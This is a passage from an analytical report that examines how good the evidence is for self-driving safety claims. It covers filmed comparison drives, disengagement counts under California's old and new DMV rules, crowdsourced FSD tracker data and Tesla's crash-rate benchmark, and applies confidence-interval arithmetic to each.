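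A side-by-side drive can be less fair than it looks, because two systems attempting the same trip may not meet the same conditions. *Waymo v Tesla Robotaxi unscientific test*, a forum post, describes three runs by each company's car. When the Tesla came to a traffic cone lying in the road, its human driver took over, perhaps too soon. By the time the Waymo arrived, somebody had moved the cone and stood it up. Neither system had to deal with a fallen cone unaided, so the comparison doesn't show which would have done better.

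The person filming also chooses how to decide the winner. In December 2024, a Tesla enthusiast's video compared FSD with a Waymo between the same two points. *Tesla vs Waymo self-driving test has FSD 13 arriving at the destination*, published by Notebookcheck, reports that the Tesla took 15 minutes 40 seconds and the Waymo 43 minutes, largely because the Waymo couldn't use motorways. Travel time matters to passengers but doesn't measure safety, and a car could shorten it by breaking the speed limit. The article gives the Tesla's software version as 12.3 in one sentence and 13.2 in another, which would matter to anyone trying to repeat the drive.

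When reporters from the *San Francisco Standard* ordered one car from each company for the same trip at 9.15 in the morning, the Tesla cost $5.80 and the Waymo $20.36, according to Supercar Blondie's *Tesla Robotaxi goes head-to-head with Waymo in race across San Francisco*. One trip is enough to compare prices at that time, but it is a poor way to compare the driving, especially as Tesla's permit there required a human driver.

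### What three clean runs prove

Suppose that a system has the same chance *p* of failing each time it attempts a scenario, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

**upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)**

This is the calculation behind the rule of three, with runs in place of miles. It uses the exact formula because the rule of three is inaccurate when there are only a few runs.

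| Runs, all clean | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Three clean runs out of three are therefore compatible with a system that fails 63% of the time. It takes 59 clean runs to bring the limit below 5%. If one run fails, the tester needs 93 runs in total to support the same claim.

These limits hold only if the tester decided on the number of runs beforehand and reported all of them. Someone who makes 20 runs and publishes the best three can't use the row for three. The limits also don't hold if the software changes halfway through, because the runs then come from two different systems.

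### Critics' failure videos

Dan O'Dowd, who founded the Dawn Project, also runs Green Hills Software, which sells software to carmakers. He says the campaign is about safety, but his business interest is a reason to look closely at how the group makes its videos.

In an August 2022 video, a Tesla on a Californian racetrack drives along 110 metres of straight track between cones towards a child-sized mannequin. WhichCar reports that the car was set to 40 mph and that the driver was told to brake only after hitting something. The video appears to show three impacts.

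The first dispute was over whether FSD was on. Stumpf (2022), in *Controversy Erupts Over Video of FSD Tesla Striking Child Mannequin*, explains that the edited footage showed the car's screen without the icon that should have appeared. The website Electrek concluded that FSD had never been engaged, and Musk called it a "scam video". The group then released raw footage that appeared to show FSD running, and the driver signed an affidavit. Tesla's lawyers demanded that the group take the video down. In a letter Gizmodo obtained, they wrote that it showed "unsafe and improper use" of the software.

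WhichCar asked the group how many runs it had made in total, which is needed to estimate the failure rate. By the same calculation in reverse, three impacts in three runs would imply a failure rate of at least 37% in that scenario, while three in 30 would imply something nearer 10%. According to Stumpf, when owners tried the experiment with their own dummies, some cars stopped or steered around the dummy and others hit it. Their set-ups differed, so these results can't be added up, but they suggest that the failure was real and didn't happen every time.

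The group's next test was better documented. The Dawn Project (2022) says it used FSD Beta 10.69.2.2 on a dry public road in Goleta, California, at speeds from 15 to 55 mph, and filmed the screen on each run. Somebody pulled a mannequin across the car's path 15 times, and the car hit it every time. If those were all the runs, a failure rate below 82% in this mix of conditions is hard to believe.

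A television advertisement has room for little of this detail. The group's 30-second Super Bowl spot in 2023 showed Teslas hitting mannequins and passing a stopped school bus, while a narrator said that FSD was endangering the public. The Los Angeles Times article *California billionaire ramps up attack on Elon Musk’s Tesla* (2023) reports Musk's reply that the advertisement would make more people aware that a Tesla "can drive itself (supervised for now)".

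The 2024 advertisement was weaker evidence. It used a news report about a Tesla that hit a student getting off a school bus in North Carolina, alongside the seal of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal crash investigator. According to The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Denies Involvement with The Dawn Project's Super Bowl Ad*, the board had not authorised the use of its seal or investigated the crash, and The Dawn Project removed the seal. Electrek (2024) noted that nobody yet knew whether FSD had been on.

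In June 2025 the group recreated a similar situation on a quiet street in Austin. A Tesla Model Y started a few hundred yards from a school bus facing it in the other lane. As the car accelerated towards 25 mph, the bus driver switched on the flashing red lights and extended the stop arm, and a volunteer put a child-sized mannequin in the car's path (Streetsblog USA, 2025). The Dawn Project (2025) says that FSD 13.2.9 passed the bus and hit the mannequin in all eight runs.

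Accounts of the day differ. NewsNation's *Safety concerns emerge as Tesla robotaxis prepare for launch* reports six runs and says that the car went through at full speed. Dnistran (2025), in *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies*, writes that the car braked too late. In a later report to Congress, the Dawn Project said that the car hadn't braked in any run. The number of runs makes little difference, because eight failures out of eight imply a failure rate of at least 69% in this set-up, and six out of six imply at least 61%. Whether the car braked matters more to an engineer, who would want to know whether it failed to detect the mannequin or detected it too late.

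Some of Tesla's defenders objected that no human could have stopped in time either. That may be true of the mannequin, but the car had enough room to stop for the bus. A car at 25 mph can stop in less than 30 metres, and this one was much further away when the lights came on. Two former Tesla employees independently supported this part of the video, telling Reuters that they had seen similar clips inside the company.

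Education Week (2026) reports that Waymo's cars have also passed school buses illegally, with nine cases recorded by Atlanta's schools since May 2025. A running count is better evidence than a chosen clip because nobody picked the nine cases for effect. But without the number of stopped buses the cars encountered, the count can't show whether Waymo handles them better or worse than Tesla or human drivers.

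### Turning filmed driving into a test

Filmed driving becomes a test when the organiser sets the scenarios and pass criteria beforehand, repeats each scenario and publishes every run. Setting the scenarios in advance stops the organiser from searching for ones that give the desired result, and stated pass criteria prevent arguments afterwards about whether a late stop was good enough. Repeating each scenario shows whether the car's behaviour is typical or a one-off. The organiser should also record the software version, the settings, the weather and anything the driver did.

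*Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025) reports that the Chinese car website Dongchedi tested driver assistance in 36 models in July 2025, using six motorway scenarios and nine in city traffic. No model passed every scenario, and the average pass rate was 35.74%. When a simulated child ran into the road, 58% of the cars stopped safely.

Tesla's Model 3 and Model X each passed five of the six motorway scenarios, the best result in the field. In the city, the Model X passed eight of nine and the Model 3 passed five. Musk said Tesla had achieved "the top results" in China without local training data, but Grace Tao, a Tesla vice-president there, said rankings were "not the focus". Huawei's car alliance declined to comment on the "so-called test", according to GCN's *Tesla outperforms BYD, Xiaomi and Huawei in roadside ADAS tests*.

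The main weakness was that each car attempted each scenario only once. As the table shows, one clean run is compatible with a failure rate of 95%. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) points out that the two Teslas failed different motorway scenarios. The Model X drove into a marked construction zone that the Model 3 handled, and the Model 3 hit a dummy boar that the Model X avoided. Three models from another brand, Aito, also had inconsistent results. A second round might well have changed the ranking.

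Luck can produce an impressive score in a field this large. A car with an even chance in every scenario would pass at least five out of six about 11% of the time, so about four out of 36 such cars would do so. Luck is a less likely explanation for both Teslas coming top, and the result is reasonable evidence that Tesla's system was among the better ones in these situations. But some cars missed scenarios because of damage, and for some of the harder scenarios Dongchedi used only the best car from each brand. Critics also alleged that people had interfered with some runs or blocked sensors. Dongchedi replied that the conditions were standardised and that the results applied only to the scenarios it had used.

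That last limit also applies to the best track tests, including regulators' approval tests. Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* describes a programme that rated nine cars in 2025, partly on how well they inform and cooperate with the driver. Such a programme allows much fairer comparisons than a YouTube race, but it still can't cover every situation on the road, and developers who know the scenarios can train their systems for them.

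A failure rate on a track does not translate directly into a failure rate per mile, which also depends on how often the situation arises. If a car fails 5% of the time in a situation that it meets once every 100,000 miles, it will fail there once every 2 million miles. If it fails only 0.1% of the time in a situation that it meets every 100 miles, it will fail there once every 100,000 miles, or 20 times as often. Testers can measure how often the car fails on a track, but they need records of ordinary driving to know how often each situation arises.

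## What do disengagement counts measure?

Disengagement counts come from ordinary roads rather than test tracks. Companies, campaigners and volunteers divide the miles a system has driven by the number of times it stopped driving, and treat the result, miles per disengagement, as a score for the software. But the result also depends on the driver, the route, the purpose of the drive and the definition of a disengagement.

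### How a takeover becomes a number

Several things have to happen before a moment on the road becomes an entry in a table.

1. The car meets a situation. The route, weather and traffic determine how often it meets a hard one.
2. The system responds. If it detects a fault that it can't handle, it hands back control, and that is already a disengagement.
3. If it carries on, the driver decides whether its response is good enough, usually before knowing how things would turn out.
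4. If the driver takes over, somebody decides whether the event counts. Some schemes also ask whether it was critical, meaning that safety required the takeover.
5. Somebody divides the miles by the number of events.

Drivers have to decide early whether to intervene, so the disengagement count depends heavily on how cautious they are. Suppose two people each drive 10,000 miles in the same model with the same software, and each meets 100 doubtful moments, two of which would end in a crash if the driver did not intervene. The cautious driver intervenes 90 times, including in both dangerous moments, and has no crashes. The relaxed driver intervenes 10 times, misses one of the dangerous moments and crashes once. Judged by the count alone, the relaxed driver's car looks nine times better, with 1,000 miles per disengagement compared with 111 for the cautious driver's.

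Counting only critical disengagements reduces this difference, but the driver then has to guess what the car would have done next. Inattentive drivers may also miss moments that others would call critical.

The route can matter almost as much. *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving* (Hetzner, 2025) gives volunteers' figures for FSD version 13.2 of 724 miles per critical disengagement on motorways and 40 in cities. At those rates, a driver who did 90% of their miles on motorways would average 267 miles per critical disengagement, and one who did 90% in cities would average 44, even if both used the same software and were equally cautious.

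The purpose of the drive also affects the count. *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* (2020), an article from the law firm Fenwick, repeats a journalist's example of a company that tests a buggy new build near its Californian headquarters while its commercial service runs smoothly in Arizona. The company's Californian count would be very high but would reveal little about the Arizona service. Some companies also plan disengagements, for instance to see how the car handles a malfunction they have created.

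Rewarding a low disengagement count gives drivers a reason to delay taking over. With version 14.3.3, Tesla began showing FSD users how far the car had driven since the last intervention, along with their longest streak. Chuck Cook, an experienced FSD tester, warned that this "incentivizes not disengaging when it might be necessary", according to the news site Tesla Oracle. Cook had no data on whether drivers were waiting longer. But the counter resets to zero whether a takeover was unnecessary or saved a life, so a driver who wants to keep a 500-mile streak has a reason to delay even a necessary one.

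Fenwick argues that public disengagement counts discourage companies from running tests that need many takeovers, even safe and useful ones, because high counts make a company look unready. Some people in the industry have accused competitors of choosing easier routes over time and presenting the resulting drop in disengagements as progress.

### California's reports

For years California was almost the only state that required companies to disclose disengagements. Its rules, in force since 2014, applied to every manufacturer with a permit to test automated driving systems on public roads, with or without a safety driver. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the reports annually. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) gives a total of more than 9 million miles for the year to November 2025.

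The reports left out most of the driving compared here. Companies did not have to include Level 2 systems, so neither FSD (Supervised) nor openpilot appears. They also did not have to report disengagements under deployment permits, which cover commercial services such as Waymo's driverless taxis. The rules did not cover driving on private roads, in other states or in simulation either. According to CBT News, Tesla has reported only 562 autonomous test miles in California since 2016, and none since 2019. Nearly all of those miles date from 2016, the year of its promotional video.

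Companies also interpreted the rules differently. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) called disengagements a "messy statistic" because teams reported different things. The Robot Report likewise complained that each company had to decide for itself what counted as a disengagement in the 2023 data.

*Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, summarises earlier research on the period from September 2014 to November 2018. Companies reported 159,840 disengagements in 3.67 million miles, or one every 23 miles. But two companies accounted for about 147,000 of them, and described every human takeover only as "operator takeover". The earlier researchers dropped those records. After further exclusions, they had 5,731 left to analyse, less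 than 4% of the total.

Khan and colleagues examined the reports for 2022 and 2023. Human drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements, in some cases "out of an abundance of caution". Only 4% of the reports contained a distinct description of what happened. The researchers used these descriptions to attribute 24% of the disengagements to the system's predictions of what other road users would do, 21% to planning, 17% to perception and 17% to general system problems such as hardware. The rest mostly involved vehicle control or the car's estimate of its own position. The DMV hadn't given companies a list of causes to choose from, and the researchers warn that their own categories describe shortcomings in the system, generally not root causes.

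The latest reports still led to a ranking of companies. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives mileage and disengagement figures for three companies. The last column below adds the 95% confidence interval from the Poisson model.

| Company | Test miles, 2025 | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,300 to 99,300 |
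| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 16,600 to 22,400 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 735 |

The intervals don't overlap, so the differences are unlikely to be due to luck. But the intervals don't account for where the companies drove or what their test drivers were told to do, so they don't show that Zoox's system was three times as good as Waymo's. The DMV says it did not design the reports for comparing companies. Consumer Watchdog compared them anyway, and called it "frightening" that Uber planned to use Nuro's technology. Nuro's figure had also fallen, from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646. The totals can't show whether the software got worse or Nuro moved on to harder tests before its planned robotaxi launch.

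Even one company's figures can mislead when compared across years. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) reports that Waymo averaged 29,945 miles per disengagement in the year to November 2020. Hetzner gives 17,311 for 2023, and the 2025 figure is 19,234. The 2025 figure is about a third lower than the 2020 one, yet Waymo has since extended its driverless service to 11 metropolitan areas. A likelier explanation than worse driving is that Waymo now uses safety drivers mainly for new places and new software, while its easier miles are in commercial service and no longer count toward the average.

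Companies disliked the reports from the start. Fenwick quotes one founder who called them "woefully inadequate" as a sign of readiness for commercial use, and a tweet in which Waymo said they did "not provide relevant insights". The federal study independently supports the companies' main complaints, about missing context and vague wording, although companies also have an interest in discrediting an unflattering number. Fenwick's argument that the reports discouraged simulation is less convincing, because companies were free to publish simulation results alongside their road mileage, and Fenwick itself urged them to do so.

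### The rules that replaced them

The California DMV announced on 28 April 2026 that it had adopted the final replacement rules after a year of consultation (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The Teamsters union sued the DMV in August over the parts that allow driverless heavy trucks (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*). The DMV was still issuing truck-testing permits later that month (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*).

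The California DMV says in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it dropped disengagement reports because they did not provide "meaningful safety insights". The reports mixed real failures with routine and precautionary takeovers. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets out six kinds of report for companies that test on public roads.

| Report | What triggers it | When and with what details |
|---|---|---|
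| Collisions | A crash in California that falls under the June 2025 version of the federal Standing General Order | The full federal report, by the federal deadlines, even if the federal government rescinds the order |
| System failures | A test driver takes over, or brings the car to a safe stop, because of a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving | Monthly, with the time, coordinates and cause |
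| Immobilisations | A vehicle with no driver stops in a travel lane and needs someone to intervene | Monthly, with the time, place, duration and method of removal, and whether it blocked emergency services or railway tracks |
| Miles travelled | Any driving in autonomous mode on public roads | Monthly, for each vehicle, with separate totals for testing with and without a driver |
| Hard braking | The system brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds and cuts the speed by at least 3 m/s, where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher | Monthly, with the object that triggered the braking, its distance and the closing speed |
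| Notices of noncompliance | A police officer alleges that the vehicle broke a traffic law | Within 72 hours of receiving the notice, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority |

Police have been able to issue the notices since 1 July 2026. Four of the reports (system failures, immobilisations, mileage and braking) become compulsory 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be late August 2026 if the period began on the day of adoption. In its February outline, the DMV proposed extending the reports on system failures, immobilisations and mileage from testing to commercial deployment, which would close one of the largest gaps in the old system. The rules still do not cover Level 2 systems. EVXL's *Tesla vs. Waymo* (2026) reports that Tesla criticised the DMV's proposals on crash and system-failure reporting and objected to minimum test mileages.

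The system-failure report should filter out many precautionary takeovers, but companies face a difficult decision about which events to report. A test driver might brake because the car is edging towards a cyclist. If the company concludes that the software was working normally and the driver was just being careful, it doesn't have to report the event, though the old rule would have required it to. The definition covers degraded performance as well as outright breakdowns, so a clear misjudgement by the software ought to count. Even so, two honest companies could easily classify the same event differently.

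Hard braking is more objective because instruments can measure it and the threshold is the same for everyone. But hard braking can be good driving, as when a child is in the road, or a fault, as when the car brakes for a shadow. Companies must name the object that triggered the braking, or state that the system recognised none, which should help to separate the two. However, a car that fails to brake generates no braking report. The mileage reports also don't distinguish motorways from city streets, and the standard system-failure report doesn't include the software version, though the DMV can ask for it when it investigates an incident.

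### The FSD Community Tracker

California's rules don't cover FSD (Supervised), so people who want a disengagement rate for it usually rely on data from volunteers. Elias Martinez, an early FSD tester, hosts the FSD Community Tracker, a website that collects reports from Tesla drivers. According to *‘Elon is gambling’* (Hetzner, 2025), drivers log problems on the car's touchscreen during a trip and upload them later, and the project publicly recognises its top contributors every week.

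The FSD Community Tracker counts a disengagement when the driver has to steer, brake or accelerate to correct the car. It doesn't count a light tap on the accelerator, a turn signal or a change made with the scroll wheel. A disengagement is critical if it involves a safety issue, such as avoiding an accident, running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road. Problems with lane choice, merging or courtesy are non-critical.

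These definitions are clearer than California's old ones, but they still rely on the driver's judgement. The critical category also includes any "unsafe action", and a bad merge can be very dangerous even though it is labelled non-critical. The tracker ranks contributors with more than 1,000 miles on a version by their percentage of drives without a disengagement. Contributors who care about their ranking have the same reason to hold off on disengaging as drivers with a streak to protect. Selection bias is also a problem, as it is with testimonials, because the contributors are volunteers.

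Dominik Roth extracted the tracker's underlying data in June 2026 and calculated rates for several versions. Others have quoted the tracker at different times, including Electrek in *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding* and the analyst Gordon Johnson, whose claims appear in *Teslas FSD safety metrics sharply deteriorating says analyst*.

| FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement |
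|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 (Roth) |
| 11.4.4 | 208 (Roth) |
| 12.6.4 | 209 (Roth) |
| 13.2.9 | About 340 in July 2025 (Hetzner); 395 (Roth) |
| 14.1 | 732 soon after release (Electrek); city-only peak of 4,109 (Johnson) or 9,300 (Roth) |
| 14.2 | City-only figure of 809 (Johnson); 1,051 for version 14.2.2.5 (Roth) |
| 14, all releases to June 2026 | 1,950 (Roth) |

The three figures for version 14.1 differ by up to a factor of 13, although all come from the same website. They cover different dates and roads, and probably very few events.

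Both Musk and his critics have used the tracker. In January 2025, Musk shared a comparison in which motorway miles per critical disengagement rose from 85 with version 12.5 to 724 with version 13.2, and wrote, "This is what exponential improvement looks like." Two points can't show that growth is exponential, because a straight line fits them equally well. The figure for cities, where driving is usually harder, rose only from 21 to 40. Hetzner adds that some of the version 12.5 data came from builds that predated a major change to the motorway software. Progress after that change looked much closer to linear.

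Electrek used the tracker to argue the opposite. Its editor had expected version 14 to reach 800 to 1,200 miles, and judged the release a disappointment when the tracker showed 732. In response to complaints about crowdsourced evidence, he wrote that it was "literally the best data available", since Tesla wouldn't release its own. He was probably right, but there may still be too little data to support his conclusion.

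Electrek mentions just over 4,000 miles of driving, so the figure of 732 almost certainly comes from six critical disengagements in about 4,400 miles. With six events observed, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from 2.2 to 13.1. Six or more events would occur less than 2.5% of the time if the expected number were below that range, as would six or fewer if it were above. Dividing 4,392 miles by these limits gives about 340 to 2,000 miles per critical disengagement. The data were therefore compatible both with no improvement on version 13.2.9 and with a result far better than Electrek had hoped. The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation assumes that the miles are typical and that all the drivers use the same standard for what counts as critical.

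### Did version 14 get worse?

In March 2026, Johnson said that FSD's safety metrics had collapsed. City miles per critical disengagement had peaked at 4,109 with version 14.1 in October 2025 and dropped to 809 after version 14.2. The report of this claim doesn't give the number of critical disengagements behind the peak. If there was only one in 4,109 miles, the 95% interval runs from about 740 to more than 160,000 miles. That interval includes 809, so the 80% fall could be due to chance.

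Roth considered three explanations for the apparent collapse. New users might disengage more often, since Tesla had offered version 14.2 as a free trial to about 1.5 million vehicles. The software might have got worse. Or the early peak might have been a fluke from a few unusually clean drives. Roth accepted the third explanation and rejected the other two, but did find a temporary deterioration in version 14.3.2.

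The third explanation is the most convincing, because the interval around the early peak was extremely wide. Roth's reasons for rejecting the others are much weaker. To test for the effect of new users, Roth removed everyone with fewer than 50 miles and found that the share of drives without a critical disengagement changed by at most half a percentage point. But an average driver covers 50 miles in a day or two, so many new users would have stayed in the data. Half a point can also be a large change, since a rise from 1% to 1.5% in the share of drives with a critical disengagement is a 50% increase.

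To test whether the software had got worse, Roth compared individual drivers' records on versions 13 and 14. Only 17 of the 387 testers had usable figures for both versions. Twelve of them did better on version 14, and the average share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by 1.6 points. If the two versions were equally good and each driver's result were a coin toss, at least 12 of 17 would do better on version 14 about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. More importantly, the comparison doesn't test Johnson's claim, which was about a fall between versions 14.1 and 14.2. Version 14.2 could be worse than 14.1 even if both were better than version 13.

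According to Roth, a driver's figure is also missing for any version on which they had no critical disengagements, so the 17 drivers compared are only those who had at least one on each version. Roth points out that this excludes drivers who improved to a perfect record. It also excludes drivers whose records went from perfect to imperfect, which would be evidence of a decline.

Roth's "most telling number" is that 76% of testers' records for version 14 have no critical disengagement. This figure depends on reading blank entries as no critical disengagements. But Roth says that the database stores 100% as the number 1, so a tester whose drives were all free of critical disengagements would presumably have a 1 there, not a blank. Even if that reading is right, the figure isn't impressive without mileages. At an average of one critical disengagement every 1,000 miles, 76% of testers would have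 none if each drove about 270 miles.

Roth also reports that version 14.3.3 was recovering from the deterioration in 14.3.2, based on the share of drives with no disengagement of any kind. That version also introduced Tesla's streak counter. The software may have improved, or drivers may have become more reluctant to take over, and the tracker can't separate the two.

There is still fairly good evidence that version 14 needs fewer critical takeovers than version 13, since even the 1,051 miles for version 14.2.2.5 is well above the 395 for version 13.2.9. Roth claims an improvement of five to eight times, but the estimate behind this claim, 1,500 to 2,000 miles, is only about four to five times the version 13.2.9 figure, and the mix of drivers also changed. It is still unknown whether the software got worse after version 14.1, so neither Johnson nor Roth had a good basis for their conclusions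 when Johnson announced a collapse and Roth ruled out a decline.

### Forecasting from six points

Roth then predicted that in 2031, with a range of 2030 to 2033, FSD would match the reliability at which Waymo removed its safety drivers. The forecast assumes that miles per critical disengagement will keep doubling about once a year. It is based on six points: one data-rich release from each of versions 10 to 14, and the June 2026 average for all of version 14, which overlaps with the fifth point. Roth gave each point twice the weight of the one before, so the June average counts slightly more than the other five together.

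The forecast range of three years around 2031 is too narrow by Roth's own account. Roth says that by 2032 the 90% prediction interval for miles per critical disengagement spans roughly a factor of 100. That is about a factor of ten either side of the central line, or more than three years of progress at the assumed pace.

The target is also doubtful. Roth and Johnson both say that Waymo removed its drivers at 30,000 city miles per disengagement, a figure that probably comes from the 29,945 miles it reported for 2020. That was an average for one year of testing, and nothing in the reports makes it a threshold for driverless operation. Waymo's later averages were well below it, while its driverless service was growing. Waymo's figure also covers every disengagement it reported to California, where professional test drivers were at the wheel, whereas the tracker's covers only those that volunteers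 considered critical. Roth converts 30,000 city miles into 48,000 miles of mixed driving because 62% of the tracker's miles are in cities. The conversion is correct only if motorway driving produces no critical disengagements.

Roth's forecasts for individual states also assume that where the tracker had recorded no critical disengagements, as in Nevada, Florida and several other states, the true figure must be better than the one observed. But by the rule of three, 3,000 miles without a critical disengagement in Nevada would still be compatible with a rate of one every 1,000 miles.

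Roth also divides Tesla's 5.3 million miles per major crash by the tracker's 1,950 miles per critical disengagement and gets about 2,700 critical disengagements per crash. Tesla's figure counts crashes that happened despite the drivers' supervision, and the takeovers may have prevented many others, so it doesn't follow that only one critical disengagement in 2,700 would have ended in a crash without a takeover. The two figures also come from different sets of drivers and roads.

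### What a useful record would contain

Disengagement records would be much more informative if they included what drivers and companies now leave out. Khan and colleagues recommend consistent descriptions of the driving scenario, location, junctions and signals, road surface, weather and traffic, and offer their list of causes as a template. The table adds the information missing from the records in the cases above.

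| Field | What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Initiator | Driver, remote operator or system | Separating human caution from faults the system detected |
| Cause | One of a fixed list of causes, plus a plain description | Comparing companies and finding repeated faults |
| Location | Coordinates, road type, junction and manoeuvre | Repeating the situation in a test |
| Conditions | Speed, weather, light, road surface and traffic | Checking whether the system was within its operating conditions |
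| Software | Exact version, hardware and settings | Comparing one release with the next |
| Purpose and driver | Ordinary trip or planned test; customer or professional | Excluding deliberate failures and comparing similar drivers |
| Exposure | All miles driven by the system, by road type and version | Calculating rates for the same mix of roads |
| Outcome without a takeover | The simulated result, its severity and the assumptions | Separating needless takeovers from those that prevented harm |

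The car should log miles and takeovers automatically, because people who have to press a button may forget uneventful trips or leave out embarrassing ones. Someone other than the driver should then classify the events, ideally without knowing the software version, so that hopes for a new release can't influence the labels.

The simulation is the hardest part. Engineers use the recorded positions and speeds of everything around the car to build a virtual copy of the scene just before the takeover. They then let the software continue driving and see whether it hits anything, and how hard. In the example of the two drivers, a perfect simulation would show that two of the cautious driver's 90 takeovers and one of the relaxed driver's ten prevented a crash. Adding the crash that the relaxed driver failed to prevent gives two for each driver, so the underlying rate is one crash every 5,000 miles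 for both, although the cautious driver took over nine times as often.

Real simulations are much less certain, mainly because other people would have reacted. If the car had kept edging towards the cyclist, the cyclist might have swerved or braked. A developer that assumes everyone else reacts quickly will predict few crashes, so it should publish its assumptions and show how the results change if people react more slowly. It can also test the simulator on similar moments when nobody took over, since the real outcome is known.

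California's new rules require companies to report every system failure "irrespective of the results of simulations", so they can't omit a failure because a simulation predicted a favourable outcome. The DMV can also ask for up to 30 seconds of sensor data and video from before a failure, along with the commands the system gave. An engineer could use these to reconstruct the event.

Tesla reportedly already measures part of this. Former employees told Reuters that two large screens in its Utah office displayed miles between driver interventions for FSD, and one recalled that the figure "would go up and down like the stock market" without consistently improving. One person's recollection is weak evidence, and changes in routes or drivers could have caused the swings as well as changes in the software. If the screens covered the whole fleet, small samples would be unlikely to explain them.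 Tesla said in February 2026 that FSD had driven more than 8.2 billion miles. At one critical disengagement every 1,950 miles, even a thousandth of that distance would include about 4,200 disengagements, enough to estimate the rate to within about 3%. With that much data, the dispute over version 14.1 could focus on differences between drivers and roads instead of a handful of events, but Tesla doesn't publish the data.

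## Are a developer's own crash statistics better evidence?

Tesla publishes how often cars using FSD (Supervised) crash. The cars report crashes and miles automatically, so unlike testimonials and videos, these statistics include drivers who would never write a post and provide both numbers needed to calculate a crash rate. In *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), Tesla answered press reports of crashes by calling anecdotes "not a substitute for rigorous analysis and billions of miles of data". Tesla was right about anecdotes, but an analysis can use billions of miles of data and still not be rigorous.

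### The claim

Until late 2025, Tesla published one combined crash figure for FSD and Autopilot. In July 2025, its chief financial officer said a car using FSD was ten times safer. By October, the combined figure was one crash per 6.36 million miles and the claim had fallen to nine times safer, according to *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More* (Nedelea, 2025).

In November 2025 Tesla began reporting on FSD alone. O'Kane (2025), in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, describes the report as the company's most detailed so far. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reports that cars using FSD in North America had 715 major collisions in just over 3.6 billion miles, or one every 5.1 million miles. The "U.S. average" was one every 699,000 miles, so Tesla claimed seven times fewer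 major collisions.

The claim has grown since then. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reports 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million miles, against a U.S. average of one every 660,000. The ratio rose from 7.3 to 8.0, but more than half of the rise came from a change in the benchmark. FSD's distance between collisions grew by about 4%, while the U.S. average fell by about 6%, presumably because Tesla switched to newer federal data. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, in the newsletter Motorhead (2026), reports that the claimed ratio had reached nine by November 2026.

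### How Tesla calculates it

Tesla explains its method most fully in *Article 39*, a dashboard it prepared for European regulators. Tesla counts a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or another pyrotechnic restraint, such as a seat-belt tensioner, and as minor if it sets off neither but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. It attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any moment in the five seconds before it, regardless of who was at fault. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, calls ignoring fault good practice, and it does prevent a developer from excluding crashes by blaming someone else.

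American vehicles in general don't send anyone such records, so Tesla builds its benchmark from two federal sources. It takes the miles driven by all vehicles and divides them by the estimated number of vehicles involved in police-recorded crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow truck. In the February 2026 edition, 3.3 trillion miles divided by nearly 5 million vehicles gave one vehicle involved in such a crash every 660,000 miles.

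The federal sources don't separate motorways from other roads in the way Tesla does, and they have no category equivalent to Tesla's minor collisions. Tesla fills both gaps with ratios from its own manually driven cars. Those cars had about three minor collisions for every major one in 2025, so Tesla assumes that American vehicles in general do too. The claims about minor collisions and non-motorway driving therefore don't independently confirm the main claim. If the estimate for major collisions is three times too high, the other estimates will be too.

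### Airbags and tow trucks

That estimate is probably about three times too high. Tesla counts one of its own cars only if a restraint deploys, but it counts other vehicles if they were in a crash that needed a tow truck. Many such crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. As Tesla describes it, the count for other vehicles includes every vehicle involved, so a car that drove away seems to count if another needed a tow.

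Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides. The combined figure for FSD and Autopilot fell from ten times the national average to about three times. Two other researchers checked the calculation and agreed with it. Because the error is in the benchmark, the correction should reduce the later claims for FSD alone by a similar factor, from seven times to a little over two and from nine to about three.

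Tesla does explain why it chose this source. It considered three federal databases. One covers police-reported crashes of all kinds, about 72% of which damage only property, and another covers only fatal crashes. The third, with the towed vehicles, comes closest to Tesla's own definition. That is a reasonable way to choose between whole databases, but the towed-vehicle database also records whether airbags deployed, and Tesla doesn't address the option of selecting only those crashes.

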